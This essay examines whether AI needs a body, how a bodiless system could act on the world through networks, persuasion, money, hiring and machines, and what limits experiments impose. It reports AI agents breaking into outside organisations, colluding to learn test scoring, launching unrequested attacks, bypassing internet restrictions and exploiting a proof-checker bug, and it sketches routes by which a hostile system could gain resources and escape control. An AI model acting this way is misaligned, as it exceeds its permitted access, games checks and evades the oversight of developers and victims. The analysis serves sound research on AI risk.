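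In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested how much an animal's own movement matters in learning to use its sight. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other round in a small gondola, so the two saw much the same things. The walkers learned to judge depth and put out their paws to meet an approaching surface, but the riders did not. The riders caught up after a couple of days of moving freely in the light.

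Language models get some of the benefit of intervention second-hand, by reading about other people's experiments. Developers also let models act during training, for example by having them write a program and run it to see whether it works. In ARC-AGI-3, where nobody explains the rules, Astra had to find them by making moves and observing the results. *Intelligence without Robots* was therefore right that a system can learn by acting within software. These cases are consistent with the theory that intervention is important for learning, but they contradict the prediction that a system needs limbs to intervene.

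### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Some parts of his case have held up better than others.

Part of the argument for a body is about the amount of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun has estimated that two million nerve fibres carry about 20 megabytes a second from the child's eyes, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in total over that time. He put the text used to train a large language model at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, some 50 times less. The comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the eyes, and much of what they send is repetition. People born blind develop general intelligence without any of this visual data. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so their case is stronger evidence against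 the importance of the total number of bytes than against the importance of a body.

LeCun also argues that errors build up when a model produces text one piece at a time. If each piece has an independent chance *e* of going irreparably wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At *e* = 0.01, that is 37 per cent for 100 pieces and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but errors need not be independent or irreparable, because current models can notice a mistake and go back. A model has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which would have been very unlikely if it behaved as the formula describes.

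LeCun also argues that language is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, and that predicting every detail of a video is hopeless because nobody could predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. He wants systems to predict a more abstract description of what happens next, which would leave out the movement of the leaves but include a falling branch. A system could then predict the results of several actions and choose the best one.

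This argument is against relying on text, but it doesn't require a body at every stage. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, who worked with LeCun at Meta, showed this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The model could plan movements for arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and it succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of its attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Like the kittens in the gondola, it needed only a little experience of action after a lot of watching.

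### Spatial tests and household robots

The 2025 evidence on spatial reasoning mostly favoured LeCun. *Thinking in Space*, by Yang and colleagues, tested models on 288 videos of indoor scenes with more than 5,000 questions, such as how far apart two pieces of furniture were or which way to turn to reach a door. People averaged 79 per cent, and the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 45. Reasoning step by step in words did not help the models, but asking them to map the room improved their answers about distance. They evidently had some spatial knowledge that they did not use well by default.

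Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, put language models in charge of a simple wheeled robot for *Butter-Bench* (2025). The tasks were all parts of delivering butter to someone in an office, such as finding the right package and noticing that the person had moved. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, against 95 per cent for people. The models had most trouble with spatial plans of several steps and with social understanding, and versions specially trained for physical reasoning did no better.

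Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, so they can't show what current ones are unable to do. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't show this either, because the games take place on flat grids where nothing slips, spills or breaks.

Robots do better when their training includes some physical experience. The company Physical Intelligence built its model π0.5 (2025) on a system that had already learned from text and images from the web. It then trained the model on several kinds of data, including about 400 hours from wheeled robots with arms working in homes. In the first stage of this training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and labelled pictures. The finished model generates a short text instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements to carry it out. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that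 were not in its training data, though not reliably.

Much of the robot's knowledge of plates and kitchens came from the web, which counts against the view that a mind must begin with a body. But the robot could not have moved its arms properly without examples of movement, which suggests that text and images alone are not enough.

Brooks remains sceptical about household robots. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he points out that hardware takes a long time to spread. He first heard a talk in 1987 about a self-driving car on a motorway, and in 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator, had a licence for only about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. Remote staff still have to tell those cars what to do in some unusual situations, such as when a power cut puts out a traffic light.

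In a companion post, Brooks says that nobody has demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He also hasn't seen a solid demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. These are an expert's judgements rather than test results, and Brooks has his own robot company. But he also co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows how often machines that work in a laboratory fail in real homes.

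The predictions about language, relevance and abstract thought have mostly failed, while those about dexterity and ordinary physical competence have held up so far. An AI system could be brilliant at mathematics and very bad at nursing, and Dreyfus and Brooks would have expected only the bad nursing.

### Supplying the body

Rao's case against fears of AI depends on a link between agency and experience. He thinks that talk of a superintelligence with its own goals makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to be a bat or a salamander. Such a system needs a coherent experience of a world, and Rao says that being situated and being embodied help to produce one. A situated system has a position in space and time and a boundary between itself and everything else. An embodied system also consists of matter that it cares about and may try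 to protect or enlarge.

Rao allows that a robot body could supply both, or that developers could structure a system's training in some other way. He grants that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, may have had a very limited experience of this kind. If developers then greatly increased such a system's abilities, aligning its goals with human ones might become a coherent problem. He thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

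Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that if powerful agency requires a robot body, people can build AI systems with robot bodies. He asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever make such a system, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to. Byrnes rejected the first possibility because "never" is a very long time, the second because nobody has solved the problem of giving AI systems safe goals, and the third because developers might eventually run something like the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann a hundred times faster and in many copies. He also suggested that a system could live in a virtual body, in which case making more of them would take only computers.

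Byrnes's reply makes Rao's argument much less reassuring. A need for bodies would be an engineering requirement that companies are already trying to meet for commercial reasons. It might slow them down a good deal, since robots are expensive and break, and Brooks thinks new research ideas take ten to twenty years, sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He expects hardware to take decades more to spread, but training a mind might not require robots to be widespread. Developers can also pool what a thousand robots learn and copy the result into machines that have never moved, which nobody can do with children's experience.

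None of this refutes Rao's theory of mind, which would gain support if the first powerful AI agents turned out to need years in robot bodies. Byrnes accepts the need for a body for the sake of argument and asks what would follow, so he doesn't have to disprove it. His reply works less well against Dreyfus, who thought a machine would need something very close to a human body, as well as human needs and a human upbringing. Engineers can't supply those just by adding arms and cameras. But even if a machine without them could never understand the world as people do, Dreyfus would still have to show that it needs that kind of understanding to make plans that work.

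## How a system without a body can act on the world

In Discover Magazine's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, Kyle Munkittrick objects that every argument about dangerous AI assumes that a system can affect the world beyond its computer, and he can't see how it "gets hands". Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, thinks it would not need hands, because any electronic device or process within reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites and the global economy, would serve as its fingers.

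They may both be right, because acting on the world covers three achievements of very different difficulty:

- Causing a physical effect. The greenhouse program opens a vent, or emails a neighbour who opens it.
- Holding resources against opposition. The program keeps control of the greenhouse while the grower tries to get it back.
- Doing without human help. The program keeps the greenhouse, its own computer and the power supply working after everyone has left.

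The usual proposals for how a system might do these things come down to five means.

| Means | What the system needs first | What it could obtain | Who can refuse or interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | A connection, and the skill to use or break into other computers | Information, computing power, control of accounts | Network owners, security staff, the system's developer |
| Persuasion | A way to reach people, and their attention | Support, donations, favours | Each listener, the platform that carries the messages, the developer |
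| Money | An account that somebody lets it use, and something to sell | Goods, services, computing time | Customers, suppliers, banks, the account's legal owner |
| Hiring | Money or another inducement, and a way to contact workers | Any work that people will do for it | Workers, their legal employer, the authorities |
| Machines | Equipment with motors, and access to its controls | Whatever the equipment can do | The owner, or anyone who can cut the power |

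Each of these can lead to the others. A persuasive system could raise money, hire workers and have them install machines. But people must either provide or fail to guard most of what it needs to get started.

### Computer networks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

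The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them.

Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, malicious software from the model Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

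The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed similar behaviour in a simulation. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The institute used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, so the figure doesn't describe the public product. Astra may have started such attacks more often than Sol, or just been better at finishing them.

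Munkittrick's argument that a closed network would trap a dangerous system holds if the network really is closed, but these incidents show that developers can be wrong about that. But the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were about hacking, so they are weak evidence about what an agent would do during ordinary office work.

Developers could still interrupt their agents. After an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run. It said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Stopping an agent would be much harder if it had copied itself to computers its developer did not control.

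### Persuasion

An AI system needs no special access to persuade people, because millions of them already exchange messages with AI systems every day. The best evidence on how well this works is a June 2026 preprint, since updated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

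In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with the control group.

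| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters still lost to the AI system after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

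The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which is worrying because it suggests that false claims may also persuade. None of this suggests that the systems had found an irresistible way to manipulate people.

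In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, although the canvassers had to type and could not use their voices or faces.

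The sums were small. Claude's 1,528 conversations raised about £325 more for the charity than the same number of control conversations would have. People may be much more careful with larger amounts, or if the AI system asks for money for itself.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A system would therefore have to keep talking to people if it needed their lasting support, but not if it needed a single favour.

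A persuasive system also has to reach its audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that identity checks can keep it off a platform, and that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes on a political conversation. In mass campaigns, the number of people who see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. Developers also have some control because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

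The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives two examples from outside the laboratory. When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT-4o, which tended to flatter people, large numbers of users demanded it back. A language model also caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These examples show that software can attract loyalty and draw crowds by accident, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smart system could do if it were trying. Doing it on purpose is harder in one respect, because the crowd has to do something useful to the system, and people who are willing to attend a parade may not be willing to do more.

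### Earning and spending money

A system that earned its own money would depend less on what people chose to give it. Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, has tested whether AI systems can earn money by having them run several small businesses. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

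Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It lost the most by buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes better results with newer models and tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses became rare. A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less because it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Claudius still could not pay suppliers without going through a human.

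Claudius faced mild opposition from its customers. Anthropic's employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods. One convinced it, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had won the actual job, and the organisers had to take back control. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that Wall Street Journal reporters got an AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock.

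These systems failed to keep even a fridge of snacks from people who were playing around. The models are now old, though, and Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training them to be helpful. If so, Claudius may have lost its stock because it was too accommodating, and a less accommodating system of similar ability would have kept more of it. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson has mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit.

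Andon Labs gave its next agents larger budgets. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. After five months, just over $60,000 remained, which would last less than eight more months if losses continued at the same rate. etailment reports that the shop had taken about $20,000, roughly as much as Andon Labs had paid Anthropic for the use of Claude. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

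In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, received about $21,000 to run a café. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food service and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). It also ordered 6,000 napkins, and tinned tomatoes that were not in any dish on the menu. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

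Neither trial had a human-run business for comparison, and plenty of new shops and cafés lose money under human managers. Still, an agent whose sales barely cover its own computing costs can't build up a fortune. Mona was better at paperwork than at making money. It dealt with utilities, suppliers and public authorities, which shows that an agent can get many institutions to cooperate when a real company backs it.

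Agents can also trade on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, they bought and sold employees' belongings without asking the owners to approve each deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and used the results of one to exchange the actual goods. The agents could make binding deals only because the people involved had agreed beforehand to let them.

### Hiring people

Agents have already recruited people to do physical work. Mona advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent also screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers by itself. In San Francisco, Luna hired two full-time workers and later dismissed one.

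Andon Labs is the legal employer in San Francisco and guarantees the workers' pay, so the workers did not have to trust an AI system to honour a contract. The company has also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. An agent without a company behind it would have to pay workers in advance, find people willing to risk not being paid, or deceive workers about who was hiring them.

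The workers also use their own judgement. In an interview quoted by Slashdot, one of Luna's clerks said he sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because doing so would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover, mistaking it for a loose coaster. He called Luna a decent manager, but also said it was "almost like I'm running the store".

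After a report of shoplifting, Claudius asked an employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It gave up when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

An agent could instead hire people for single tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search profiles, contact people and pay them in stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions an offer of $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The site claims more than 500,000 registered people, but heise online's *Rent a human* notes that humans write some of the requests and that some tasks are nonsense. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing.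 The site suggests that many people would accept paid work from an AI agent, but it is poor evidence that agents offer much of it.

Hired workers don't need to understand what their work is for. Someone planning a burglary could pay one person to photograph a building and another to deliver a ladder, and neither would have much reason to refuse. Workers' refusal is therefore a weaker safeguard against plans that can be split into tasks that look innocent on their own than against plans that need skilled people who would recognise what they were making, or a large workforce that stays for years.

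### Directing machines

The greenhouse program directs a machine whenever it opens a vent, and software already runs lifts, pumps, production lines and Waymo's driverless cars. Causing a physical effect this way doesn't take much intelligence if somebody has installed and connected the motor. But a program is limited to what its machines can do, so even one that controlled every motor in the greenhouse could not replace a blown fuse.

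General-purpose robots would remove much of this limit. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. If that is right, a sufficiently capable AI system could get much more out of existing robots. But it could not make more robots just by being clever, and Brooks expects new hardware to take decades to spread.

A system could get control of machines by hacking them, by persuading somebody who had access, or by being given permission. Munkittrick thinks people would have to be very foolish to give permission. His example is Skynet, the fictional AI system in the *Terminator* films. The military connects Skynet to its network and to a fleet of armed robots as soon as the system is ready. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to put AI systems in charge of robots anyway and to congratulate themselves on being bold.

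The business trials support Yudkowsky and Soares here, at least for tools less dangerous than weapons. Andon Labs connected its agents to bank accounts, phones and security cameras to see what would happen. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a service that lets other people hand their businesses over to agents with similar access. So far, the evidence of AI systems controlling physical machines comes mostly from cases where people allowed it. The owners of the robots consented to the trials by Andon Labs, Meta and Physical Intelligence, while the unauthorised incidents of 2026 involved access to computers.

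### From a few helpers to an economy

Munkittrick dismisses the idea that an AI system could trick its own programmers, but that dismissal is hard to maintain after the results on persuasion. His stronger point is that a few deceived people could not open a giant factory that ran every stage of production without human help. He writes that even the most brilliant system could not restructure the economy overnight. He would start to worry once robots did all the work.

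Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system could act in many ways. It could ask, pay, trick or blackmail people, and with internet access it could do anything a remote worker or hacker can do. They add that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough, though that depends on how much experiments can be sped up.

Having several means of acting helps a system only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of the five means has a 20 per cent chance of giving a system what it needs. If the chances are independent, at least one will work 67 per cent of the time. Now suppose the developer switches the system off half the time, which blocks all five, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance the rest of the time. Each still works 20 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 46 per cent.

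A plan that needs several steps in succession is much less likely to work. If the system must persuade a donor, turn the money into a business and then recruit workers, and each step has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has less than a 1 per cent chance. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement between Munkittrick and his opponents. Munkittrick pictures a long plan in which everything has to go right, while his opponents have in mind a system that tries one route after another until something works.

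Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with imprisoned crime bosses is fair in one respect, because most human leaders act almost entirely through other people. But a crime boss usually builds the organisation before going to prison. Its members know each other, profit from the business and fear what will happen if they disobey. The comparison therefore shows that a leader can keep power without using physical strength, but not how a newcomer with no organisation, reputation or means of threatening people would gain power in the first place.

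Munkittrick is mostly describing a system that operates without human help, and he is right that nobody has observed one. People stocked Claudius's fridge, served Mona's coffee and paid for Luna's computing. Munkittrick also admits that a hostile system might disrupt communications networks, which would do serious harm without requiring a robot economy. Yudkowsky and Soares have good evidence that a system can cause physical effects, because AI agents have opened a café and had people deliver goods and stock shelves.

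The evidence is thinnest on whether a system can hold resources against opposition. Claudius could not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained something nobody had meant to give them, and for about a week afterwards OpenAI did not know that the agents were responsible. But going unidentified is easier than resisting someone who knows where the system is running and wants to switch it off. The business trials did not test that either, since Andon Labs could have cancelled Luna's credit card at any time.

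## The limits set by experiments, time and materials

Even if people carried out an AI system's every instruction, it would still have to wait for crops to grow and parts to arrive, and better planning would not make the crops grow faster. Economists describe this as diminishing marginal returns, which means that when one input increases and the others stay fixed, each addition eventually helps less than the one before.

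Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the idea to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of a model that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and Amodei asked what these copies would run out of. He guessed at five limiting factors:

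- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
- Data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. Even a very powerful AI system could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Human constraints. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials all slow things down.
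- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei concluded that superhuman AI would make a substantial difference but would not transform the world within days. He was mainly describing systems that do what people want. A hostile system would not wait for a regulator's approval, so human constraints would limit it only where somebody enforced them. The other four factors apply whatever a system's goals are.

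### A ceiling on speed

Suppose the greenhouse grower wants to develop a tomato that survives cold nights. The project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent on reading, planning and analysing results and 20 on growing test plants. An AI system takes over the thinking but can't make the plants grow faster.

| Speed of thinking | Weeks of thinking | Weeks of growing | Total weeks | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
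| Normal | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

The first tenfold increase saves 72 weeks and the second saves about seven. As a formula, with *e* for the share of time spent on experiments and *s* for the speed of thinking:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*) ÷ *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some of the work can be divided among processors. As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ *e*, so the maximum is 2 in a field that spends half its time on experiments and 100 in one that spends 1 per cent.

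Finishing in a fifth of the time could still give a decisive lead over a competitor. The formula also assumes that the system sticks with the same project and needs the same 20 weeks of growing, but a clever planner might change both.

### Mathematics and software

Experiments take up little of the research time in fields where a computer can check the answer. The program Lean, for example, verifies every step of a suitably written proof. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most of AI's recent discoveries came in areas where checking is fairly quick. Each month, AI agents were solving several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had been open for decades.

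Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026. AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with Lean proofs. They translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain much greater control of it.

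Quick checking helps only if the check is sound. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no way to stop the cheating.

AI research also depends on experiments, since researchers need to train models to find out whether an idea works. These experiments keep getting larger. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, but they would all need chips to run their experiments.

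### Facts that nobody has measured

The blogger Curtis Yarvin makes a much stronger claim in *The diminishing returns of intelligence*. He thinks the smartest people already have most of the benefit that intelligence can give, because intelligence is a way of finding patterns and few remain for a greater intelligence to find. He concludes that AI poses no risk at all.

His main example is the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody has seen. A very clever AI system might guess better than any human by studying the emperor's DNA and portraits of his relatives, but the emperor's doctor would always do better with a pair of calipers.

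The example is sound, but it doesn't support the claim that few patterns remain to be found. Yarvin also applied that claim to weaknesses in computer systems, and the flaws found in Linux count against it, because the code was public and many skilled people had read it. The Erdős problems needed no new measurements either. Evidently people had missed a good deal in information they already had.

If a measurement really is missing, a system can try to obtain it, for example by asking the doctor or paying somebody who knows him. Intelligence helps it decide what to measure and persuade people to measure it, but some measurements need a particle accelerator that takes years to build.

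Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that a lack of observations limits the concepts an AI system can form, as well as the facts it knows. They imagine a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onwards. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If AI systems need to form new concepts from observations of the world and test them by experiment, the pace of experiments may limit progress. Nobody has run the test as they describe it, and today's models are also trained on later science.

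### Novices in a laboratory

Knowing what to do is only part of the work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with the rest of the work. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

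The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety filters were switched off. Both groups received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

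Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

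Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a beginner can copy a technique more easily from a video than from a description. But not all the failures were due to poor manual skill. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer of these reasoning errors. The trial also provides little evidence about a system that could hire trained technicians instead of teaching beginners.

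The number of people who can do such work matters to an argument that superintelligence adds little to the biological threat. The argument is that a system connected to nothing can't hurt anyone, so any danger comes from the tools it can reach, such as biotechnology. On this view, people can already reach those tools, so a hostile superintelligence would be one more dangerous actor among many.

Suppose 100 people could each cause a pandemic that ended civilisation, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The expected wait would be about 100 years, and adding one equally dangerous AI system would shorten it by about a year. With 1,000 such people, the expected wait would be about ten years, and the AI system would shorten it by about four days. On this view, the more urgent danger is specialised software that gives more people the ability to cause such a pandemic.

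The conclusion depends on treating the AI system as no more dangerous than one person. If the system were a thousand times as likely as one person to cause the pandemic, it would cut the 100-year wait to about nine years. The system also matters more if few people have the ability, and the trial suggests that beginners do not gain it easily, with or without 2025's models.

### A 21-hour search and four years of work

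In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found an odd pattern of repeated DNA, with only general direction from the company's scientists. A similar pattern first drew attention to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes.

The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to about 20. One agent then noticed regular repeats beside one enzyme's gene. Anthropic said in a statement cited in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that this kind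 of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had not published the work but had shared drafts and key findings with Claude while using it for coding and writing. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he says he can't be sure. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists have no access to them. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, say that session records show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA itself. These records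 cover only the search, so they can't show what the model had learned beforehand.

Whichever account is right, the search relied on a lot of earlier physical work. Other scientists had collected DNA from soil, seawater and elsewhere. In an experiment published in 2022, another team had infected bacteria with one of the viruses and recorded the RNA that appeared. Anthropic's agents and biologists could reuse those data without waiting for the samples to be collected or the experiment to be run.

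Anthropic's laboratory then put the repeated DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and confirmed that it produces small RNA molecules. As Perfil notes, the company has not shown that the enzyme is active or worked out what the system does. The fairer comparison for Claude's 21 hours is with the weeks or months of expert searching, because Mestre's group spent its four years also studying the enzymes in detail. Even by that comparison, Claude saved a great deal of time on one stage of the research.

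### What simulation can replace

If a computer could predict how every molecule behaves, biologists and chemists would need far fewer experiments. In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, titotal, whose field is computational physics, argues that such calculations have limits that would also apply to a superintelligence. Even for a system that knows the laws of physics, working out their consequences is the hard part.

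In quantum mechanics, an exact description of several electrons needs a number for every combination of their positions. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and two electrons have a million combinations. A water molecule has ten electrons and therefore 10³⁰ combinations, far more than all the world's computers could store.

Chemists avoid this by approximating. A popular method, density functional theory, tracks only the overall density of electrons, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid however many electrons there are. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating energy from density, and the usual substitutes make some large errors. Common versions badly underestimate the band gap, the energy an electron needs before a semiconductor can conduct, so a materials scientist may still have to make a sample and measure it.

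Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, describes a more general limit that he calls computational irreducibility. He argues that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to work through the steps, which an AI system would also have to do.

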